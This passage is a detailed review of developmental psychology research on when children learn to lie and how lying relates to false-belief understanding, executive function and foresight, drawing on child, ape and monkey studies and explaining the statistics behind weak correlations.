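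Children keep getting better at lying after they can avoid naming the toy. Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, tested 196 children aged 9 to 11 with a trivia game that let them cheat by looking at the answers. Those who better understood that two people can interpret the same thing differently were better at maintaining their lies. Physical evidence can make lying harder. Klafka describes an experiment by Evans and colleagues (2011) in which children who looked under a forbidden cup spilled its contents, so they had to explain the mess as well as deny looking. Older children gave more sophisticated explanations.

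### Sending a competitor to the wrong place

In the peeking test, a child can lie with a single word, often prompted by an adult. Other experiments require children to make someone believe a particular false thing. In *Small-scale deceit*, Chandler, Fritz and Hala (1989) gave 50 children aged 2½ to 5 a board game in which a puppet hid treasure and left footprints leading to it. Even some of the youngest children wiped away the footprints or laid a false trail to an empty container. The researchers concluded that children can deliberately create false beliefs well before age 4.

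Sodian and colleagues (1991) challenged this conclusion. In their experiments, children under 4 needed a lot of prompting and rarely predicted what the searcher would think. They also laid misleading trails even when they were supposed to help the searcher, so a false trail may not show an intent to mislead, since a child may lay one just because they enjoy making footprints.

In another test, Sodian (1991) had children watch someone hide a reward in one of two boxes. A puppet robber, who would keep whatever he found, then asked where the reward was. Most 3-year-olds pointed to the box with the reward, while 4-year-olds readily pointed to the empty one. Peskin (1992) tested whether children could hide a preference from a puppet that always took the sticker they said they wanted. Three-year-olds kept naming their favourite even after losing it repeatedly.

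These tests may underestimate young children, who have to follow a story and respond when an adult asks. Klafka let children intervene in a puppet show without asking them to lie. A puppet called Maxi hid a toy in one of two boxes and left. Some children then met a bear that wanted to steal the toy, and others met a friendly frog that wanted to clean it. Including the frog let Klafka distinguish children who were trying to mislead from those who were just pointing carelessly.

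Among 3-year-olds, 8 of 18 misled the bear puppet at least once, and 2 of 15 misled the frog puppet. The difference was much smaller among 2-year-olds, with 6 of 21 misleading the bear and 4 of 21 the frog. The groups were small, and even the 3-year-olds told the bear the truth more often than they misled it. But some 3-year-olds seem to have misled the bear on purpose. Six physically stopped it from getting the toy, and none did this to the frog. The 3-year-olds also did not mislead the puppets more often as the trials went on, so they had probably not learned to do it by trial and error during the test.

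Hiding information may be easier than supplying false information. *36-month-olds conceal visual and auditory information from others* (Melis, Call and Tomasello, 2010) found that 3-year-olds were more likely to disobey an adult when she could not see what they were doing. To do this, a child has to know what the adult can see, but does not have to expect her to believe something untrue.

### Why 3-year-olds point to the right box

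Psychologists have two main explanations for why most 3-year-olds help the robber. Sodian argues that the children do not yet understand that pointing to the empty box would give him a false belief, so they see no reason to do it. The other explanation is weak inhibitory control. The children may want to mislead the robber but be unable to stop themselves from pointing to the reward, because they have spent years pointing to things to show people where they are.

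Russell and colleagues' (1991) windows task supported the second explanation. A child and an opponent compete for a chocolate in one of two boxes. Each box has a window facing the child, so only the child can see where the chocolate is. The child points to a box, and the opponent opens it and keeps any chocolate inside. If the box is empty, the child gets the chocolate. Many 3-year-olds pointed to the chocolate for 20 trials in a row and lost it each time. A child doesn't need to understand beliefs to notice that pointing to the empty box wins, so a missing concept of belief doesn't explain why the 3-year-olds kept pointing to the chocolate.

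Carlson, Moses and Hix (1998), in *The Role of Inhibitory Processes in Young Children's Difficulties with Deception*, tested the two explanations more directly by varying how the child could mislead. Pointing at the empty box requires strong inhibitory control because the child has to override a habit, while marking it with a misleading picture requires less because children have no such habit with pictures. In three studies, 3-year-olds often deceived with the picture but failed when they had to point. If they had seen no reason to mislead their opponent, they should have failed with both.

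This is good evidence that weak inhibition causes many of the failures with pointing. The bird game also supports this explanation, since children of the same age struggled to make a false claim even when they had nobody to deceive. However, neither experiment shows that 3-year-olds have a concept of belief. A child may have learned only that opponents go to the box with the picture, which is enough for tactical deception but not for deliberately creating a false belief. Misleading a competitor is therefore an unreliable test of whether a 3-year-old understands false beliefs.

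Across these tests, false denials appear at 2 or 3, before children reliably understand false beliefs. Most children can point a competitor to the empty box at about 4, when they also begin to pass the Maxi story, and they can usually keep a lie consistent only from about 6 or later. The Polish results make it doubtful that 2-year-olds who deny peeking are lying, so their denials are weak evidence that lying does not require false-belief understanding. The ages also cannot show whether false-belief understanding makes sustained lying possible or just develops earlier, because nearly all children who can keep up a lie are old enough to have passed the Maxi story already.

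## Whether individuals who pass one test also pass the others

Researchers give several tests to the same children, apes or monkeys to see whether individuals who pass one test also pass the others. The ages at which children pass each test do not show this. If lying well depends on understanding false beliefs, for example, children who understand false beliefs should lie better than others of their age. In children, false-belief understanding correlates moderately with executive function, weakly with lying and hardly at all with foresight. But tests of the same ability sometimes correlate no more strongly than tests of different abilities, so many of these weak correlations are poor evidence that the abilities develop separately.

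### Lying, false beliefs and executive function

The meta-analysis *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (2021) combined 47 papers with 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19. Lying had small average correlations with theory of mind (.17) and executive function (.13). If half of the children in a group lied in an experiment and half passed a false-belief test, a correlation of .17 would mean that about 58% of those who passed the test lied, compared with about 42% of those who failed it.

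Executive function was more closely related to keeping up a lie than to telling one. That makes sense, because a child who keeps up a lie has to go on holding back the true answer.

Lying and theory of mind would probably correlate somewhat even if they had no special connection. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) note in *General Intelligence in Another Primate* that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on very different kinds too. A correlation of .17 may therefore mean only that children who are bright or talkative for their age do slightly better at everything.

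The link between understanding false beliefs and lying may depend on the type of lie. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), 109 Chinese children aged 3 to 5 played a hide-and-seek game in which they could lie to benefit someone else. Children who understood false beliefs told more of these lies. Knowing what a lie is seems to matter less, as *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* found no significant correlation in Chinese 4- and 5-year-olds between telling lies and either understanding the concept of a lie or judging lies morally.

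The link between false-belief understanding and executive function is stronger. In *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, Devine and Hughes (2014) combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged 3 to 6 and found a moderate association, which in psychology usually means a correlation of around .3. The association was similar across cultures and largely the same across executive function tests, but it varied with the type of false-belief test. Planning may be an exception. Carlson, Moses and Claxton (2004) found that preschoolers' false-belief understanding was related to their inhibition but not to their planning.

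Executive function, at least as these tests measure it, probably explains only a small part of the link between lying and theory of mind. If it correlated at .3 with theory of mind and .13 with lying, and were the only connection between the two, they would correlate at about .04 (.3 × .13), much less than the observed .17.

These averages can't show whether lying well requires false-belief understanding, because a correlation can be small even when one ability is necessary for the other, as in the invented example with 100 children. Counting the children who keep up a lie but repeatedly fail false-belief tests would be more useful.

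### Unreliable tests and small samples

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between individuals instead of luck, distraction or misunderstanding. Unreliable tests make correlations smaller:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If the lying and theory-of-mind tests each had a reliability of .6, the true correlation would be about .28 (.17 / √(.6 × .6)). The peeking test may be less reliable, because each child gives only one answer to the main question. Still, both reliabilities would have to fall to about .34 for the true correlation to reach .5. Unreliable tests could therefore make a moderate link between lying and theory of mind look weak, but they would have to be very unreliable to make a strong link look this weak.

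The same correction makes executive function a somewhat better explanation of that link. If its tests also have a reliability of .6, its true correlations would be about .5 with theory of mind and .22 with lying. Their product is .11, still less than half of .28.

Tests that are too easy or too hard also shrink correlations, because nearly everyone gets the same score. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, a review, notes that great apes are almost always correct on two common tests of inhibition but succeed only 24% of the time on another. The problem is especially serious for self-recognition. Most 2-year-olds who pass the mark test are too young to pass the Maxi story, and nearly all children recognise themselves in a mirror by the time they begin to pass the story. Testing children once at either age therefore reveals little about whether the two abilities are linked. Researchers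 have to follow the same children for years or use a harder test of self-recognition, such as the delayed video.

Small samples are a separate problem. They do not make correlations smaller on average, but they make them vary more from one study to the next, so a researcher can easily miss a real one. By the usual standard, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation it is looking for. The number of children this requires is approximately

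*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(*r*)]² + 3,

where *r* is the expected correlation, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. For a correlation of .17, the inverse hyperbolic tangent is .172, and the answer is about 270 children. For a correlation of .3, it is only 85.

The 47 papers on lying averaged 108 participants each, and a study of that size has only about a 40% chance of detecting a correlation of .17. The meta-analysis describes earlier findings as mixed, but researchers would get mixed results even if the true correlation were the same in every study.

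### False beliefs and foresight

Children start to pass the Maxi story and to cover both exits of the forked tube at about the same age. Some psychologists think this is because theory of mind and foresight share a foundation. Buckner and Carroll (2007) suggested that both depend on *self-projection*, the ability to shift from the present situation to another point of view, either someone else's or one's own at another time. They thought people also use it to remember past events and to find their way around.

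Another proposal is that both abilities depend on understanding that a representation can differ from reality. Maxi believes his chocolate is in the blue cupboard, but it is not. Similarly, a child who expects the ball to fall from the left exit has to realise that this is only a prediction, or she will see no reason to cover the right exit as well.

Psychologists often cite brain imaging as evidence for self-projection. It shows that adults use overlapping brain regions when they remember events, imagine the future, think about other minds and navigate. But adults might use the same regions for abilities that they acquired separately as children. If children acquire the abilities together, those who are ahead in one should also be ahead in the others.

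Earlier studies disagree about this. *Inhibition and cognitive flexibility are related to prediction of one's own future preferences* (Ding, Miller and Clayton, 2023) cites two that found a link. In one, children who did better on false-belief tests were also better at saving resources for later, and in the other they were better at remembering to do something in the future. Ding and colleagues asked 182 British and Chinese children aged 3 to 5 what they would like when they were grown up, and what another child of their age would like. To answer correctly, a child who now prefers something made for children had to predict that this would change. The table shows how the answers correlated with other tests, before and after controlling for age and the children's knowledge of what adults like.

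| Children predicted | Theory of mind, before controls | Theory of mind, after controls | Inhibition, before controls | Inhibition, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own future preferences | .22 | −.05 | .37 | .17 |
| Another child's future preferences | .22 | .00 | .25 | .03 |

The controls eliminated the correlation with theory of mind. It had probably appeared mainly because older children did better on both tests. The correlation with inhibition remained only when children predicted their own preferences. Ding and colleagues suggest that a child thinking about her own future has to set aside what she wants now, whereas another child's wishes interfere less. If so, the inhibition score is related to a particular difficulty of this test and may not be to foresight in general.

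Schidelko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind and Mental Time Travel abilities build on joint cognitive foundations?*, made a more thorough comparison, with 395 children aged 3 to 9 in four studies. They paired tests of theory of mind with tests of thinking about other times, at three levels of difficulty:

- At the easiest level, children heard a hidden-object story like Maxi's. They also helped a monkey catch a banana by choosing a hole where one was certain to fall instead of a hole where one might fall.
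- At the middle level, they answered questions about what one person believed that another person believed. They also watched two snowballs roll into a snowman and break it, and said whether it would still have broken if one of them had not rolled.
- At the hardest level, children had to work out what a football coach thought a player believed about the coach's own wishes. They also opened one of two boxes, won a coin, and said how they would feel if the other box turned out to contain five.

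The harder tests require children to consider one viewpoint within another. For a belief about a belief, a child has to work out what one person thinks another person believes. To work out that a second snowball would have broken a snowman even without the first, a child has to go back to an earlier moment and follow a different course of events from there. If the two abilities share a foundation, children might also progress through the levels of both at about the same time.

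The first study included 20 children of each age from 3 to 8. These are the percentages who passed:

| Test | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's false belief | 35 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 95 | 95 |
| A belief about a belief | 25 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 80 | 90 |
| A belief about a belief about a belief | 35 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 65 |
| Certain and uncertain outcomes | 30 | 50 | 70 | 75 | 90 | 95 |
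| What would have happened | 15 | 20 | 25 | 70 | 80 | 85 |
| Expecting to feel regret | 5 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 65 |

Children generally passed the easier tests of each ability before the harder ones, but the two abilities did not develop together at every age. Nineteen of the 4-year-olds passed the false-belief story and only ten passed the banana test, so at least nine understood a false belief but did not prepare correctly for an uncertain future. This dissociation is in one direction only, and it could have arisen just because the banana test was harder, since children had to work out where objects would fall as well as think about the future. Schidelko and colleagues cite an experiment by Alderete and Xu (2023) in which 3-year-olds reasoned well about possibilities when the answer depended on an object's identity rather than its path.

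Three-year-olds passed the hardest belief test more often than 6-year-olds, almost certainly because the younger children were guessing. The test had one question with two possible answers, so a child who understood nothing could pass half the time. Scores that depend this much on guessing cannot correlate strongly with scores on other tests.

Three follow-up studies each examined one level and used more questions to test thinking about time. The next table gives the correlations between the paired tests after controlling for age. The last column averages the two results for each level, weighted by the number of children.

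| Level | First study, 120 children | Follow-up study | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | −.03 | .13 (92 children) | .04 |
| Middle | .26 | .17 (90 children) | .22 |
| Hardest | .11 | .00 (93 children) | .06 |

Only the .26 correlation was statistically significant. Because the follow-up did not replicate it, Schidelko and colleagues conclude that they have no robust evidence of a link at any level. They think low statistical power is unlikely to explain this, since the follow-up had twice as many snowman questions. But it also had 30 fewer children, and a sample of 90 can reliably detect only correlations of about .3 or larger. Its result of .17 is compatible with the earlier .26. The two results average .22 across 210 children, and an average that high would arise by chance less than once in 500 times if there were no link.

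The middle-level results therefore look more like a weak correlation than none. They do not establish a shared foundation, because the researchers controlled for age but not for language or general reasoning, and children who follow complicated stories well would have an advantage on both tests.

At the easiest level, which matters most for whether the abilities first appear together, the average is close to zero. However, one of the paper's reviewers found a correlation of .54 among 3-year-olds between the false-belief test and the last two of the foresight test's four trials, but no significant correlation for the first two trials or among 4-year-olds. Some 3-year-olds may have needed the early trials to understand what the game required. The reviewer found this pattern by dividing up the data afterwards, so it is weak evidence until another study confirms it.

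### When tests of the same ability disagree

*Self-projection in early childhood* (Immel, Altgassen and colleagues, 2022) tested Buckner and Carroll's proposal with 144 Dutch 4-year-olds. Over three days, each child took 12 tests, three each for theory of mind, foresight, memory for events and navigation. If self-projection underlies all four abilities, children who are good at it should do well on all 12 tests.

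The researchers had planned to combine each set of three tests into a single measure of the ability it tested, then compare the four measures. They could not, because the tests within each set hardly correlated. They then looked for a single factor behind all 12 tests, an unobserved ability that would explain why scores rise and fall together. No test was related closely enough to this factor for the researchers to treat the factor as self-projection.

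Children's scores on the three foresight tests were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of .02. In one test, children chose something to take on an imaginary trip and explained why. In another, they said what they would do at school the next day. In the third, they saw a locked box, played elsewhere for five minutes, and then chose between a key and three useless objects before going back. The theory-of-mind tests correlated slightly more with each other, at .15 on average. The average correlation between a foresight test and a theory-of-mind test was .05.

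The correlation of .05 between foresight and theory of mind does not show that they are separate abilities. If each test measures its intended ability plus unrelated errors, the correlation between two tests of the same ability estimates their reliability, which gives .02 for foresight and .15 for theory of mind. With reliabilities that low, even perfectly correlated abilities would produce a correlation of only √(.02 × .15), or about .05, which is what the researchers found. Unrelated abilities would produce a correlation near zero, which is too close to .05 to distinguish the two possibilities in this experiment.

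It is also possible that the tests were reliable but foresight is more than one ability. Remembering to take a key and describing tomorrow may be different skills that children acquire at different times. Children who passed one of the false-belief tests did slightly better than others on the imaginary trip and slightly worse at choosing the key. The largest correlation in the study, .40, was between children's ability to say what they had done yesterday and what they would do tomorrow. The first is a memory test and the second a foresight test, but the correlation may reflect their almost identical questions rather than a link between the abilities.

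Immel and colleagues point out that others had found this before them. Hanson, Atance and Paluck (2014) gave foresight, theory-of-mind and executive function tests to 90 children aged 3 to 5. After they controlled for age and language, the foresight tests did not correlate with each other or with the theory-of-mind and executive function tests. Theory of mind has a similar problem, though it seems less severe. Dowker and Frye (2025) write in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II* that psychologists still disagree about whether it is a single ability.

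To solve this problem, researchers need several tests of each ability that agree with one another, and tests of different abilities that are otherwise alike. Testing more children would not solve it. Schidelko and colleagues also recommend matching the tests more closely. Until researchers run such tests, the lack of a correlation between foresight and theory of mind is weak evidence for either side.

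### Apes and monkeys

With other primates, researchers have compared whole species as well as individuals. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to about 100 chimpanzees, 30 orangutans and 100 children aged 2½. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, which used these tests with monkeys, describes 16 tasks in six groups. Three of the groups concern the physical world, with tasks such as following a hidden object, choosing the larger amount or working out what causes what. The other three are social, and include copying a solution, understanding a communicative cue and following someone's gaze. The group called "theory of mind" tests whether the subject follows gaze and understands intentions, but not whether it understands false beliefs.

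*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that the children did better than both ape species on most of the social tasks but not on the physical ones. If humans differed from other apes only in general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues argue that humans have instead evolved a special set of social skills for learning from others and exchanging knowledge.

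Children and apes scored equally on the physical tasks partly because of how the study was designed. *Higher social skills distinctly human* (2007), a news article about the research, reports that the team chose children of 2½ because their physical skills are about the same as a chimpanzee's. Older children would presumably have done better than the apes on everything. The comparison does show that children have better social skills than apes with similar physical skills. But it may exaggerate the difference, because the experimenters were human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to understand a member of another species.

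A difference between species also does not show how abilities are related within a species. Humans could be far ahead of chimpanzees in social skills even if the most socially skilled chimpanzees were also the best at physical tasks. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* therefore compared how individuals performed across 15 tasks, testing 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-olds. Both species had a factor for spatial skills. The children also had separate factors for physical and social tasks, whereas in the chimpanzees a single factor covered both. By this analysis, social skills are a distinct ability in young children but not in chimpanzees.

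This conclusion depends on how well the tasks measured each individual. If the chimpanzees' social scores were mostly due to chance, no social factor could have appeared. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of earlier research in general in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*. They argue that researchers cannot tell whether a low correlation means two abilities are separate unless they know how reliable the tasks are.

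Researchers tested the same 43 apes every two weeks for a year and a half. The group included bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. In a typical task, the experimenter hid food in one of two cups and shook the empty one, and the ape had to infer from the silence that the food was in the other. In the only social task, the experimenter looked up at the ceiling, and they recorded whether the ape looked up too.

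Most tasks were fairly reliable, at about .75. More than three-quarters of the reliable variation came from lasting differences between apes, and the rest from how an ape was doing on a particular day. Apes that did well on one non-social task tended to do well on others, but gaze following had correlations close to zero with most of them. An unreliable test is not a good explanation for these low correlations, although it is for the Dutch children's foresight scores.

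However, the apes could get food in all the non-social tasks but never for following the experimenter's gaze. The non-social scores may therefore correlate with each other partly because some apes are keener to work for food or pay more attention, and Bohn and colleagues themselves suggest attentiveness and motivation as possible causes. With only 43 apes, the study could also have missed a correlation of .3, since it could reliably detect only correlations of about .4 or more.

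A second study, *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026), included more social tasks and found a similar pattern. It covered six tasks with 48 apes and added data from other tasks that the same apes had done. Non-social tasks again correlated substantially with each other, but social tasks did not correlate with non-social tasks or with one another. So an ape that is good at following attention may be no better than others at understanding a communicative cue. In an Association for Psychological Science article, *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Bohn cautions that nobody has designed tests specifically to measure the different parts of ape cognition.

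Two species can also have similar average scores and still differ in how often one individual does well on everything. In *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025) tested three basic parts of theory of mind in 40 Barbary macaques and 60 rhesus macaques living in semi-free-ranging groups. They measured whether the monkeys followed a person's gaze, looked longer when she reached somewhere other than where she had seen fruit go, and looked longer when she reached for a different object from the one she had wanted before. The two species had similar success on each task, but individual Barbary macaques were more likely to do well on the three tasks taken together. Each monkey saw no more than four trials of each task, so the individual scores may not be very reliable.

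Executive function is hard to divide into separate skills. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* tested 185 preschoolers and 55 chimpanzees on nine tasks, three each for working memory, inhibition and switching attention. In both species, correlations between tasks were low to moderate, and tasks meant to measure the same skill were not clearly more closely related than the others. The researchers could not determine whether the scores reflected one, two or three underlying skills. In studies of lying and false belief, a correlation with "inhibition" may therefore depend on which inhibition test the researchers chose.

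None of these ape studies compares false-belief understanding with planning or self-recognition in the same individuals. *EVApeCognition* (Sánchez-Amaro, Ebel van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) may make some such comparisons possible. It combines the results of 150 published studies from one research centre in Leipzig. The data cover 81 apes, 78 of which took part in more than one study, and the average was almost 40 studies per ape. Researchers could check whether the apes that did best in one kind of experiment also did best in another. They would have to allow for age and experience, because the experiments took place over almost two decades and an ape may have been young in one and old in another.

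## Studies that follow or train children to find what causes what

Children who understand false beliefs lie slightly more than other children their age, but this correlation has several possible explanations. Understanding beliefs may help children lie. Children may also learn about beliefs by lying and seeing people act on the lie. Or parents who talk a lot with their children may help them develop both abilities.

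Psychologists can narrow these down by testing the same children several times. For two rounds of tests, the usual method estimates four numbers, *a* to *d*:

later lying = *a* × earlier lying + *b* × earlier theory of mind

later theory of mind = *c* × earlier theory of mind + *d* × earlier lying

Suppose two children lied equally often in the first round. If *b* is positive, the one with better theory of mind will tend to lie more in the second. If *d* is positive, earlier lying predicts better theory of mind later. Researchers usually standardise the scores, so a *b* of 0.2 means that children one standard deviation ahead in theory of mind in the first round lie 0.2 standard deviations more in the second.

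However, talkative parents might improve both a child's theory of mind at 3 and her lying at 4, which would make *b* positive even if neither ability affected the other. In a training experiment, researchers avoid this problem by randomly choosing which children to train. The trained and untrained groups should then have similar parents on average, so a later difference in lying probably comes from the training.

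### Early understanding and later lying

Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of 3 years and 10 months. The experimenter closed her eyes while each child hid a sticker in one of two cups. She then asked where it was and always chose the cup the child indicated, so the child could keep the sticker only by lying. On average, the children lied in 4.6 of ten rounds in the first test, 6.2 in the second and 8.4 in the third.

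Children who understood that people can want different things increased their lying more between the first two tests (*b* = .23). Understanding that someone may not know a fact and better inhibitory control each seemed to predict the increase between the last two tests (both about .19), but these results narrowly missed statistical significance. False-belief understanding and working memory did not predict lying.

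The result for desires is weaker than it looks. In the first test, 91% of the children already understood that people want different things, so the result depends on the roughly nine who did not.

Lying predicted only one later ability, and the link was unexpectedly negative. Children who lied more in the second test were worse in the third at working out how someone with a false belief would feel (*d* = −.29). Zhao and colleagues suggest that more honest children may worry about disappointing the experimenter, and so learn more about such feelings. But this was one of only four statistically significant correlations out of 28, and chance alone would produce one or two. The researchers had tested whether each of seven abilities predicted later lying, and whether lying predicted each ability later, over two intervals.

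Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, used the same game and intervals with 104 Chinese children who were 4½ on average at the start. They found that false-belief understanding did predict later lying (*b* = .24 over the first interval and .26 over the second), controlling for language, inhibitory control and family background. Earlier lying did not significantly predict later theory of mind.

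The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Only 10% of the younger children passed the false-belief test at the start, which left few to compare with the rest. In the younger sample, false-belief understanding correlated at .12 and .13 with lying four months later, after controls for age and language. The older children's correlations, without controls, were .23 and .27. With about 100 children in each sample, chance could easily produce differences of this size.

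Wang and colleagues conclude that false-belief understanding predicts lying "but not vice versa", but this is less certain than it sounds. The correlations between lying and later theory of mind were .11 and .18, only a little lower than those between theory of mind and later lying. By the end of the study, many children scored close to the maximum on the basic false-belief tests, so the researchers added a harder one. That change made it difficult to measure how much each child had improved.

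The link may disappear over a longer period. Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman (2019) tested children at 4 and again at 6, and found no connection between lying and either theory of mind or executive function. Most children understand false beliefs well before 6, so being ahead at 4 may no longer matter by then.

### Executive function and later false-belief understanding

Longitudinal evidence is more consistent for executive function. Hughes (1998) tested preschoolers twice, about a year apart. Those with better executive function in the first test had better theory of mind in the second, even after she controlled for their earlier theory of mind. Early theory of mind did not predict later executive function. Flynn, O'Malley and Wood (2004) tested a small group about once a month and found that most children did well on inhibition tests before they did well on false-belief tests. Devine and Hughes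 also pooled longitudinal studies in their meta-analysis and found that early executive function predicted later false-belief understanding more strongly than the reverse.

Psychologists disagree about why earlier executive function predicts later performance on false-belief tests. Children may need executive function only to answer the question, because they have to avoid giving the object's real location. Or they may need it to learn about beliefs, since a child who cannot set aside her own view will learn little when someone disagrees with her. If children needed it only during the test, a child's executive function a year earlier should add little to what her current level predicts. The longitudinal results therefore fit the learning explanation somewhat better, although children who are ahead in executive function at 3 are often still ahead at 4.

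Benson (2014) tested the explanation that executive function helps children learn from experience. In children aged 3½, executive function, together with social experience relevant to beliefs, predicted how well they understood false beliefs six months later. The result fits this explanation, but Benson did not randomly assign children to have more or less executive function or social experience.

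### Teaching honest 3-year-olds about beliefs

In the best-known training experiment, *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding, Henry Wellman and colleagues used a version of the hiding game with candy and two cups. They selected 42 children aged about 3 who had told the truth in all ten rounds, even though this lost them the candy every time (Association for Psychological Science, *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*).

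The researchers randomly assigned the children to one of two kinds of training, each with six sessions, one every other day. One group learned about mental states, partly through a version of the crayon-box test that used a pencil box with something else inside. The other group learned about physical concepts, such as quantity.

After theory-of-mind training, children lied in about six of ten rounds, while the control group lied in fewer than two, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). When the researchers repeated the game on six consecutive days, both groups lied more as the days went on, but the theory-of-mind group lied more often throughout. The difference remained more than a month after the training.

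This experiment is much better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be. It suggests that theory-of-mind training is enough to make many 3-year-olds lie in this game, but it does not show that children cannot learn to lie without it. The control group's theory of mind did not improve, yet some of these children began to lie too. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who wrote the Jefferson Public Radio article, therefore goes too far when she writes that the experiment supports the claim that a basic theory of mind is a prerequisite for verbal deception.

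### Learning the winning move

A child might also learn to indicate the empty cup just because doing so wins the game. In *Watching Children Learn How to Lie*, Heyman, one of the researchers, describes an experiment in which young children played a similar game for ten days without any training. Most discovered that they could win by lying. Those with better theory of mind and executive function discovered it sooner, so these abilities may speed up the discovery without being essential to it.

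Both groups in the 2015 experiment played the hiding game, so practice at it does not explain the results. But the training may have taught children something simpler than an understanding of beliefs. It included hidden-object stories, in which the correct answer is the place where the object used to be. The winning answer in the hiding game is also the place where the object is not, so children who had practised naming an empty box may have found it easier to name an empty cup.

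The researchers argue that the children did more than memorise answers, because they used what they had learned to solve a new problem and still did so a month later. However, a habit of naming the empty place could also carry over to a new game and last a month. A third group that practised naming empty boxes without hearing anything about beliefs would help separate these explanations.

All of these experiments use much the same game, and children who are honest in it may lie elsewhere. Heinrich and Liszkowski (2021) had 3-year-olds protect stickers from a competing puppet. About half spontaneously gave the puppet false information, but fewer planned to lie when an experimenter asked them what they would do. The children in the 2015 experiment may therefore have already been able to lie, and the training may have helped them see that lying was useful in this game. The size of the effect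 is also uncertain because each group had only about 21 children. No independent team seems to have published a replication with children of the same age.

### Polite lies at 9 and 10

The experiment closest to a replication used older children and a different kind of lie. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, gave children a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag or a crumpled piece of paper. The woman who gave it said she had chosen it herself and asked how they liked it. The researchers excluded 35 children who already lied to be polite, and 14 more did not finish. They randomly assigned the remaining 66 children, aged 9 and 10, to two groups.

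For four weeks, one group read and discussed stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffs and jokes, while the other discussed stories about physical events. The researchers scored children's understanding of such stories from 0 to 8. They also scored polite lying, giving a child one point for claiming to like a present and another for giving a plausible explanation.

| Average score | Before training | Two weeks after | Six months after |
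|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind, trained group | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Theory of mind, control group | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| Polite lying, trained group | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Polite lying, control group | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Two weeks after the training, the trained group was well ahead in both theory of mind and polite lying. By six months, neither difference remained. The trained children's theory of mind had returned to its original level and their polite lying had fallen by half, as one would expect if the improvement in theory of mind had caused the lying.

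But the lessons could have encouraged polite lies more directly. The researchers left out a story about a white lie to avoid this, yet in one persuasion story a girl gets a turn on a swing by falsely telling her friend that her mother wants her home. Also, only the trained children wrote their own stories. Each group had a single teacher, so one teacher may have been more engaging than the other. Gao and colleagues call for larger, preregistered replications, in which researchers commit to their methods and analysis in advance.

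### Training in the other direction

The University of Toronto's *Learning to lie has cognitive benefits* describes an experiment by Ding, Heyman and colleagues (2018) on whether practice in deceiving improves theory of mind. Young children played a hiding game on four days. The researchers taught one group how to win by deceiving their opponent and let the others play without this help. Only the children who learned to deceive improved in theory of mind and executive function.

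This could happen if deceiving someone gives a child repeated evidence about beliefs. For example, she says the candy is in the left cup and watches the adult look there. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the final test came only a day after the training, so the improvement may have been a brief effect of practice. The evidence that theory of mind increases lying is stronger, because that effect lasted more than a month.

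Kloo and Perner (2003) found that practising either card sorting or false-belief tasks improved children's performance on the other. The card-sorting task measures the ability to switch between rules, which is part of executive function. A child sorts pictures by colour and then has to sort the same pictures by shape, but many 3-year-olds keep sorting by colour.

Kloo and Perner explain the transfer by proposing that both tasks require a child to accept two conflicting descriptions of one thing. A card can be described as red or as a rabbit, and the chocolate can be in one cupboard according to Maxi and in another according to the child. If they are right, both kinds of training may have improved a single shared skill. So transfer in both directions does not show that two separate abilities improve each other.

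### Strong effects and weak correlations

When two abilities help each other develop, psychologists call it *mutual facilitation*. For theory of mind and lying, the evidence is reasonable in one direction and weak in the other. Theory-of-mind training could have such a large effect on lying even though the average correlation between the two is only .17, because a correlation also depends on how many children already have the ability and on how much they differ for other reasons, such as how badly they want the prize.

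Suppose that understanding beliefs adds *D* lies per ten rounds, that a proportion *p* of children have this understanding, and that lying otherwise varies between children with a standard deviation of *s*. The correlation is then

*r* = *D*√[*p*(1 − *p*)] / √[*s*² + *D*²*p*(1 − *p*)].

The 2015 experiment suggests that the understanding adds four lies, and Zhao and colleagues found an *s* of about 4.5 in their first test. With those values, the correlation is .41 if half of the children have the understanding and .26 if only one in ten does. If the theory-of-mind test has a reliability of .6, the .26 falls to .20, close to the average in the meta-analysis. Theory of mind and lying can therefore be weakly correlated even if one has a large effect on the other.

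## Autistic children, deaf children and children in different cultures

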